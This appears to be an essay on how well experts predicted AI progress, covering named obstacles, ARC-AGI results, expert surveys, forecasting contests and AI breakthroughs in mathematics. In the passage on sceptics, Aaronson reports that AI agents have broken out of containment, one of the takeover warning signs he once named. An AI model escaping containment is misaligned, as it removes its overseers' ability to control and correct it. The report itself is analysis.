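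### Three bottlenecks in automating jobs

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne estimated that computers could take over jobs held by 47% of American workers, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected three engineering bottlenecks to protect the other jobs: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They scored each occupation on nine features of the work, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. These features show fairly precisely what they thought machines lacked, so a reader can examine each bottleneck separately.

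Of the obstacles that experts named, perception and manipulation have persisted most. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced, with its model Gemini Robotics 2.5, that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

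Frey and Osborne had also noticed that engineers get round this bottleneck by changing the robot's environment. The warehouse company Kiva, for example, stuck barcodes on the floor so that its robots could navigate without having to interpret their surroundings. This is often possible in factories and warehouses but mostly not in homes and hospitals.

Frey and Osborne thought the main difficulty with creative intelligence was stating what people value in creative work clearly enough to put it in a program. Image generators bypassed that difficulty from about 2022, because developers trained them on millions of existing pictures without having to state those values. In mathematics, AI systems have now solved famous problems but have shown much less ability to choose them, so this part of the bottleneck remains, at least in research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for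 AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions".

Progress on social intelligence has also been uneven. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In an experiment that Salvi and co-authors published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in online debates when it had some personal information about the other person. Both systems communicated in text, and developers have an enormous amount of written human conversation to train on. Frey and Osborne also counted assisting and caring for others as part of social intelligence, and much of a nurse's or carer's work is physical.

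### A dozen of Cremer's limitations

The table scores twelve entries from Cremer's list of 40 limitations and the list of abilities that she and Whittlestone later made from the same interviews. They include the skills that already had standard tests, several entries about how a system learns, and some of the most abstract ones. The sample favours testable entries, so its proportions are weak evidence about the full list.

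| Limitation | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Models write grammatical text in many languages | Scale |
| Reading comprehension | Passed the human score on the SuperGLUE tests in 2021 | Scale |
| Open-ended questions about pictures | Passed the human score on a standard test in 2021 | Scale |
| Mathematical reasoning | Models solve famous open problems | Scale, with reinforcement learning |
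| Learning from few examples | Works within a session, but the learning doesn't last | Partly overcome |
| Long-term planning | Works for hours on well-specified tasks, unreliable on open-ended ones | Partly overcome |
| Scalability | Companies paid for the extra data and computing power | Bypassed |
| Resisting deliberately misleading inputs | Still a weakness | Stands |
| Continual learning | Models still stop learning after training | Stands |
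| Variable binding | No agreed test | Too vague to score |
| Abstraction | Experts meant different things by it | Too vague to score |
| Conscious perception | Nobody knows how to test for it | Too vague to score |

Developers have since built systems with all four skills that had standard tests, mostly within the deep learning framework that Cremer's pessimists thought inadequate. The optimists were right about grammar. On scalability, the pessimists were right that deep learning would need disproportionate amounts of data and computing power. They expected this to make progress infeasible or wasteful, but companies decided that it was worth the money.

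Misleading inputs have been a much more persistent obstacle. Someone can make a network misidentify a photograph by altering it so slightly that people barely notice. Bartoldson and co-authors reported in 2024 that their best defended system classified about 74% of such images correctly in a standard test, and they estimated that people would manage about 90%. Their projections suggested that closing the gap by scaling alone would be impractical.

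Variable binding is a specific entry, but it is still impossible to score. While solving puzzles in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own compact notes, using short symbols for positions, lengths and rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this extraordinarily vindicating, because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic models of the world. But if a network learned the notation without anyone designing it in, a Cremer optimist could count it as support for the opposite side. Marcus points out that outsiders don't yet know much about how the system works. Critics of deep learning had said that machines needed symbols, but most had not said whether symbols that a network learned to write would count.

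### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that tests of skill reward systems for what their developers have already trained into them, and that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected that scaling up language models would not be enough. The foundation that now runs the tests offered a million dollars in prizes to test the claim that AGI needs new ideas (ARC Prize, 2024).

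| Version | Human results | Early AI result | Later or latest AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two people scored 97% and 98% | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two members of the public solved each task | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can solve every environment | Under 1% (all leading models) | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with preserved reasoning |
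| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | | |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, gives the human figures for the first two versions, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December 2026 scores. The Decoder reported that both versions were effectively saturated by the time the third appeared.

Chollet was right for five years. GPT-4o was far larger than the language models of 2019 but still solved only about 5% of the puzzles. In the 2024 contest, the best score on limited hardware rose from 33% to 55.5%. Entrants on a parallel leaderboard could use the largest commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing power, but their scores rose only to about the same level. Ideas evidently mattered more than computing power at that stage.

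OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% by reasoning at length about each puzzle, at very high cost. ARC Prize (2025) regards such reasoning systems as a new technology on a par with the invention of language models. On that view, researchers overcame the obstacle with the kind of insight Chollet had called for, because the system works out something new for each puzzle instead of relying on what it learned before. But the companies that built these systems also spent heavily on training and running them, so insight and scale both contributed. Small systems have improved too. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning score was lower, but it was measured on a different selection of puzzles.

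ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player must explore, guess the goal and plan. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize staff studied 160 attempts by two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the staff found three recurring kinds of error that explained why both models scored under 1%. But on 3 September, just over five months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks with preserved reasoning.

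ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that most of the remaining shortfall within a single game came from memory. In the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. When the software preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum, so the extra effort made almost no difference. This fits Cremer and Whittlestone's choice of flexible memory as one of their two canaries.

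Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the surrounding software deserves the credit for the score. The same gap appeared in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% when its earlier reasoning was preserved. But preserving that reasoning gives the model no hints about the games, and human players also remember their earlier thoughts, so the comparison with people seems fairer when the model can too.

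The time each version of ARC-AGI lasted has shrunk from five years to about one year and then to five months, partly because progress has sped up. The designers also build each new version around what current models fail at, so it may test one or two weaknesses that developers are close to fixing. ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to contain tasks that require new ideas.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not an AI researcher, made one of the clearest cases for a single obstacle, the lack of continual learning, which he called "a huge huge problem" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. The models started out competent but never got better at the job, whereas his human editors had learned his preferences by noticing many small things.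 He compared the models to a series of saxophone students who each play once, make a mistake and leave, so that the next student has to play from written notes on what went wrong.

Patel thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that laboratories were paying to train models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argued that this would be a waste if a human-like learner were close.

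In November 2026 he said he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models are best, because researchers can measure whether a change improves training without a theory of why. Models that can keep trying combinations of existing ideas should therefore be very good at AI research.

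Patel did not say that anyone had solved continual learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. But he no longer thinks people have to supply those abilities before AI can become much more capable. He now expects AI systems that are narrowly good at AI research to compress several years of progress into one, and to produce successors that are general in the way people are.

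A reader who had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, made nearly the same argument to Patel in June 2025. Replying to the original essay, the reader said their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. The reader expected it by the end of 2028, because once AI could program better than any human, research would accelerate and an advance otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive within months. Since then, Patel has hardly changed his description of the obstacle, but he has changed his mind about how it relates to the goal. Cremer's optimists and pessimists were divided over the same question.

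Critics have challenged the new argument on the same point. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replied that most of the work in making AGI is finding measures a system cannot game, and that Patel takes such measures for granted. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

The obstacle remains for now. In October 2026 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was still starting a company to build agents that keep learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, "totally curable". If he is right, one of the main technical reasons for the gap may soon be removed,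 but curing forgetting would not by itself make a model learn from experience as quickly as a person does.

### Which obstacles held

| Obstacle, and who named it | Named in | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation needs knowledge of the world (Bar-Hillel) | 1960 | Scale |
| Chess needs a human sense of what matters (Dreyfus) | 1965 | Bypassed in 1997 |
| Single-layer networks cannot do certain tasks (Minsky and Papert) | 1969 | Proofs hold, bypassed with more layers |
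| Networks with more layers are unpromising (Minsky and Papert) | 1969 | Insight in 1986, then scale |
| Winograd schemas need common-sense reasoning (Levesque) | 2011 | Scale |
| Perception and manipulation (Frey and Osborne) | 2013 | Stands, except in simplified settings |
| Creative and social intelligence (Frey and Osborne) | 2013 | Partly overcome, mainly through scale |
| Unfamiliar puzzles need new ideas (Chollet) | 2019 | Insight and scale |
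| Text cannot teach everyday physics (LeCun) | 2022 | Scale, for questions in words |
| Errors accumulate in long answers (LeCun) | 2023 | New training method and scale |
| Work needs continual learning (Patel) | 2025 | Stands |

These experts were nearly always right when they said that the machines of their time lacked some ability. Most of their mistakes were about what it would take to add that ability, or whether it could be added at all. Officials can therefore rely much more on a specialist's description of a current weakness than on their claim that a new approach is necessary.

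For the obstacles that AI has overcome, either people had already recorded the missing knowledge in large quantities, as with translation and common sense in text, or a computer could check the answers and let a system practise, as with mathematics and puzzles. The remaining obstacles mostly have neither advantage. Nobody has a written record of what hands feel as they fold a shirt, and a video editor may need months to find out what an employer likes. In 2025, Patel made this point about computer use, noting that developers had no large collection of recordings to train on. He quoted a comparison with trying to train GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980.

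This pattern has at least one clear exception. Networks are still vulnerable to misleading images, even though researchers can produce unlimited numbers of them and a computer can check the answers. The pattern also comes from a few well-known cases, which may be as poor a sample as the famous forecasts about flight. It would have been little use to Bar-Hillel in 1960, because to apply it he would have had to foresee that people would put much of their knowledge online and that computers would become powerful enough to learn from it.

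Progress credited to "scale" also took a good deal of thought. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had contributed more to progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They found that data had contributed more, but that it had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Crediting progress to "more data" may therefore overlook many small insights.

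### Passing a test without the ability

Sceptics reply to many of these cases that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure, in which case the obstacle was not overcome. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the Winograd schema challenge, wrote with Marcus and others in 2022 that language models had defeated it, but concluded that this did not show the models had common sense. Marcus gives a similar reply to Astra's result on ARC-AGI, and says the key question is how robust the new ability is.

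Good evidence supports the reply. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that AI researchers tend to declare a problem solved when a system does well on a benchmark, while most engineering products need another five or ten years after a successful prototype. It also grants that deep learning researchers have a history of proving sceptics wrong. Marcus predicted in September 2026 that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world work. In their November tests, Epoch AI and METR found such problems in the best models of the day, including Astra's successor.

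But a sceptic who uses the reply after every result can never be wrong. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues responded to warnings of an AI takeover by saying they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI would manage the latest achievement, then name a new one that would change their minds.

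Readers can tell the two apart by when the sceptic objects. An objection made before the result is a prediction if it comes with a new test. ARC Prize does this when it publishes a new version of its benchmark with human scores and invites developers to beat them. An objection made only afterwards might still be right, but it needs independent evidence, such as a system that passes the original test but fails a slightly altered one.

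The same standard applies to optimists. Patel proposes measuring general progress by how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game. ARC-AGI-3 is a simple version of that test, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of its levels. Yet Patel says GPT-6 still cannot learn to edit his videos.

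## How dated forecasts of AI milestones turned out

The most famous early forecasts of AI milestones were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Both achievements took nearly four times as long as they had predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years, and two years later Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

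Simon and Minsky were founders of a new field, and the dates they volunteered were too early. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of less famous experts for dates. On most of the questions with a known answer, these experts' dates were too late, with physical work the main exception.

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the same survey four times. It invites every author it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it expanded to six publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. The table gives respondents' pooled estimates of the date by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) or every occupation.

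| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis suggesting that a response rate as low as about 10% is normal for such a long list of invitations. The invitation doesn't mention that the survey covers AI risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and tend to expect HLMI sooner, so the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

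A bigger problem is that respondents may give each answer little thought. The survey takes about a quarter of an hour, and someone who has published a paper on computer vision may have no opinion about when surgery will be automated. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's date for HLMI. The region where researchers had been undergraduates made a large difference, with pooled answers of 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America. If knowledge of AI determined the dates, experience should matter more than where someone took their first degree.

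### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to have arrived by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast either way. But Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two versions. The first version alone would have given 2040, and the second 2057. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts.

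To pool the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

The curve fitting matters most for distant dates, because respondents who see fixed years give no probabilities beyond year 50. For example, a respondent might give a milestone a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve close to those points reaches 50% after roughly 150 years. If the first two answers are 1% and 4% instead, the curve reaches 50% after roughly 100 years. The date moves by about 50 years, even though few people can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 1% chance.

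Averaging forecasts can also make the pooled date sensitive to small changes. If one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive within 20 years and another is certain that it will take more than 100, their average probability stays at 50% for the 80 years in between. A slight change in either person's confidence would move the pooled date by decades.

### Every task and every occupation

Wording has the largest effect on the most important question. In 2016 the pooled forecast was 45 years for machines to do every task and 122 years for them to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was more than sixty years later in all three surveys.

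One explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot, so small differences in wording had large effects. The blogger Alexander favours this explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), pointing out that many of the experts had spent their careers on narrow technical problems and might never have considered the question in these terms.

Grace and colleagues mention several others. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they logically are. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about all occupations first estimated dates for four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too.

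The instruction about disruption probably explains little. In 2023 respondents gave full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so they would probably have given it less than a 20% chance by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI. The instruction could account for that difference only if respondents thought a disaster would more likely than not derail science before 2047.

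The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just dated the last job to be automated can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" may never think of the hardest one. The 2016 answers about AI researchers support this. Respondents put the automation of that one job 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. Once they pictured a single difficult job, they placed it much later than "every task", even though a machine that does every task would do all of an AI researcher's tasks too. Their answers were still inconsistent, since those who had studied in Asia expected AI researchers to be automated in 109 years but all occupations, which include AI researchers, in 104.

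AI Impacts could separate the effects of wording and order by asking a random group about all occupations first. For a third estimate from the same survey, respondents said what share of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it, and AI Impacts extrapolated from that rate of progress. In 2023 the median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents were asked about every task and 93 years when they were asked about every occupation. Any figure quoted as "what AI researchers expect" therefore depends on which question was used.

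### Thirty-two milestones

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for HLMI, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones. In 2023 Alexander compared the median answers from 2016 with what had happened since. Six of the 32 milestones had come earlier than expected, and six had come later or were overdue. The experts were badly wrong about only one milestone. They had been 90% sure that a machine would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

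Even that error is doubtful. The survey asked what was feasible, and few laboratories have much reason to build a champion Angry Birds player.

The 2022 survey put the same questions to a mostly new group from the same two conferences, and its forecasts turned out much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey, such as a poker program beating top professionals in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, although the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

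Alexander suspects that the good results of 2016 were partly luck. People may have a standard answer for something that sounds fairly hard, such as "about six years", and give it whatever the year. The median milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if people had simply repeated the same answer, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The forecasts in Alexander's tables also tend to be round numbers. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them and exactly ten for another six. Experts would be unlikely to give so many identical answers if they had worked out what each task still required.

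How accurate the 2016 forecasts appear also depends on how one pools the answers. Alexander credits the experts with predicting that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, exactly when it did by his scoring. Grace and colleagues published a pooled date of 2026. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* adds that deciding which milestones had been reached was partly subjective, and that accuracy on these questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on more distant ones.

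Several more milestones have since become possible to score. The table uses Alexander's median dates.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
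| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet in December 2026 |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam competition. The best human entrant scored 90.

In 2016, experts got the order of the milestones wrong as well as the dates. They expected machines to fold laundry about 45 years before machines proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the order in which experts expected machines to manage tasks and the order in which machines managed them was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. An official could not have used these forecasts to decide which kind of work AI would affect first.

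Researchers later revised their forecasts in the right direction, but by too little. In 2022 and 2023 they gave later dates than in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and an earlier date for automating AI researchers. Over the same period, they moved their forecasts for the Putnam competition and for new theorems 24 and 29 years earlier, more than for any other milestone.

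### Forecasting contests

People who forecast for prizes or reputation have an incentive to be right that survey respondents lack. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50% at the end of June 2022, three years earlier than they expected.

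Minerva came out within days of the deadline, so the forecast for 2022 would have looked far more accurate a week earlier. The forecasters also underestimated progress on two other benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading inputs. Vulnerability to such inputs is still one of the obstacles in 2026.

Alexander cites an analysis of a larger sample, 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the rule on AI questions too, but by a smaller margin (0.88 against 1.25 on the scale used). Metaculus users may have asked harder questions about AI. Their predicted date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033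 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose for a while, and fell sharply again in the spring of 2022.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to reward persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. The tournament lasted four months and involved 169 superforecasters and subject experts, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

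The olympiad was one of several AI results that forecasters had thought unlikely. Alone it would prove little, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Across four questions on AI benchmarks, however, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Across all the tournament subjects with known results, the two groups were about equally accurate. Technical knowledge therefore seems to have helped with AI in particular, although even the experts were too cautious.

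In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Its "experts" are a broad group. Of the 277 who answered in *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks.

In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. It then wrongly treated the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Someone certain that 2030 will fall halfway between moderate and rapid should answer 50% for each, without believing that either has a 50% chance. The institute revised its report after critics explained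 the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no good option for people who expected less.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked the forecasts of several groups against about 18 months of progress. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

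| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
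| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Three of Todd's own panel forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd attributes these misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. His forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one, which continued.

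Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. If forecasts for December are scored in October, one that AI passed in April already counts as too low, but one that AI will fail to reach cannot count as too high until January. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high, is an example of the second kind. Still, this bias cannot explain a score of 94% where one of the more optimistic panellists had expected 32%.

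Forecasters also did well on some questions. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there have been none. Respondents to AI Digest's public survey for 2025 also did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and were interested enough in AI to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, a subject such people are likely to follow closely.

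In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel still expected a slowdown. The leading systems could then complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected them to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. That implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, compared with seven months for the slowest trend METR had reported. The median superforecaster said 2028, so the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, unlike in 2022.

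### Mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts about an easier milestone, whether AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving one. They gave a 20% chance by 2030 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a 60% chance by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less.

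In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

The researchers' median forecast was thirty years, but the event happened in less than two. Forecasters of human-level AI have also traditionally chosen thirty years, a pattern Alexander calls Platt's Law after the writer Charles Platt. That is long enough that nobody will ask which current research could lead there. The LEAP forecast was only slightly better. Its 20% chance by 2030, spread evenly over the years, gives about 4% for the first year, and the solution came within that year.

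Few individuals did better. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Leading mathematicians also misjudged the progress that led to these results. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models solved under 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", because for many of them only about a dozen relevant papers existed for a model to learn from. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that solving even one of the problems he had seen was well beyond the models of the time.

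Tao and Gowers understood the problems far better than any AI researcher, but they had no special knowledge of how fast training methods would improve. The obstacle Tao identified probably did limit systems that rely on having similar text in their training data. Developers overcame it with reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems whose solutions can be checked than on papers about each topic.

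A simple extrapolation would have done better, at least if made at the end of 2025. The best score had by then risen from under 2% in November 2024 to 40%, so the odds of success had grown at least thirtyfold in about 14 months. Nine more months of growth at that rate would give a score of nearly 90%, close to the actual 94%. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had access to most of the problems, although nobody could have given a model the answer to Navier–Stokes in advance.

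The extrapolation would not have given a date for Navier–Stokes either, because nobody knew what benchmark score would correspond to solving an open problem. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This was reasonable in 2025, and many specialists agreed, but the gap was small enough for AI to cross within months.

### Dates without reasons

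Todd wrote down why he expected a delay, so readers can see which belief was wrong. They cannot do this for the median date of 2054. The researchers behind it may have thought that AI lacked creativity, that it could not keep a long proof consistent, or that no company would pay for the attempt. Each belief would now call for a different revision. Researchers who doubted AI's creativity should perhaps expect faster progress in physics too, while those who doubted the funding have learned mainly about companies' willingness to pay.

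Suppose two experts both say in 2026 that AGI is ten years away. One thinks that only continual learning is missing and that AGI would follow within a year of it. The other thinks that AGI mainly requires much cheaper computing. If someone solves continual learning in 2028, the first expert should change the date to 2029 and the second should hardly change it. If a survey had recorded only "2036" for each expert, they would appear to agree, and readers would not know what to expect after the breakthrough.

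Cremer's interviews, by contrast, asked about obstacles but not dates. A better survey would ask experts to name the most important obstacle, give a test for whether it has been overcome and a probability that it will be, and estimate how long the milestone would take after that. Answering would take longer than choosing a year, so fewer people would reply. LEAP does part of this. Its forecasters explain their answers in writing, and in the spring of 2026 it asked them which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.

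Forecasters sometimes revise a date because they have changed their minds about an obstacle. When the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier in 2022, one user gave a reason that others could examine, unlike the date itself. The user said Google's new language model had convinced them that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore", because Google could now improve its models by spending more on computing.

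### The dates that remain open

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

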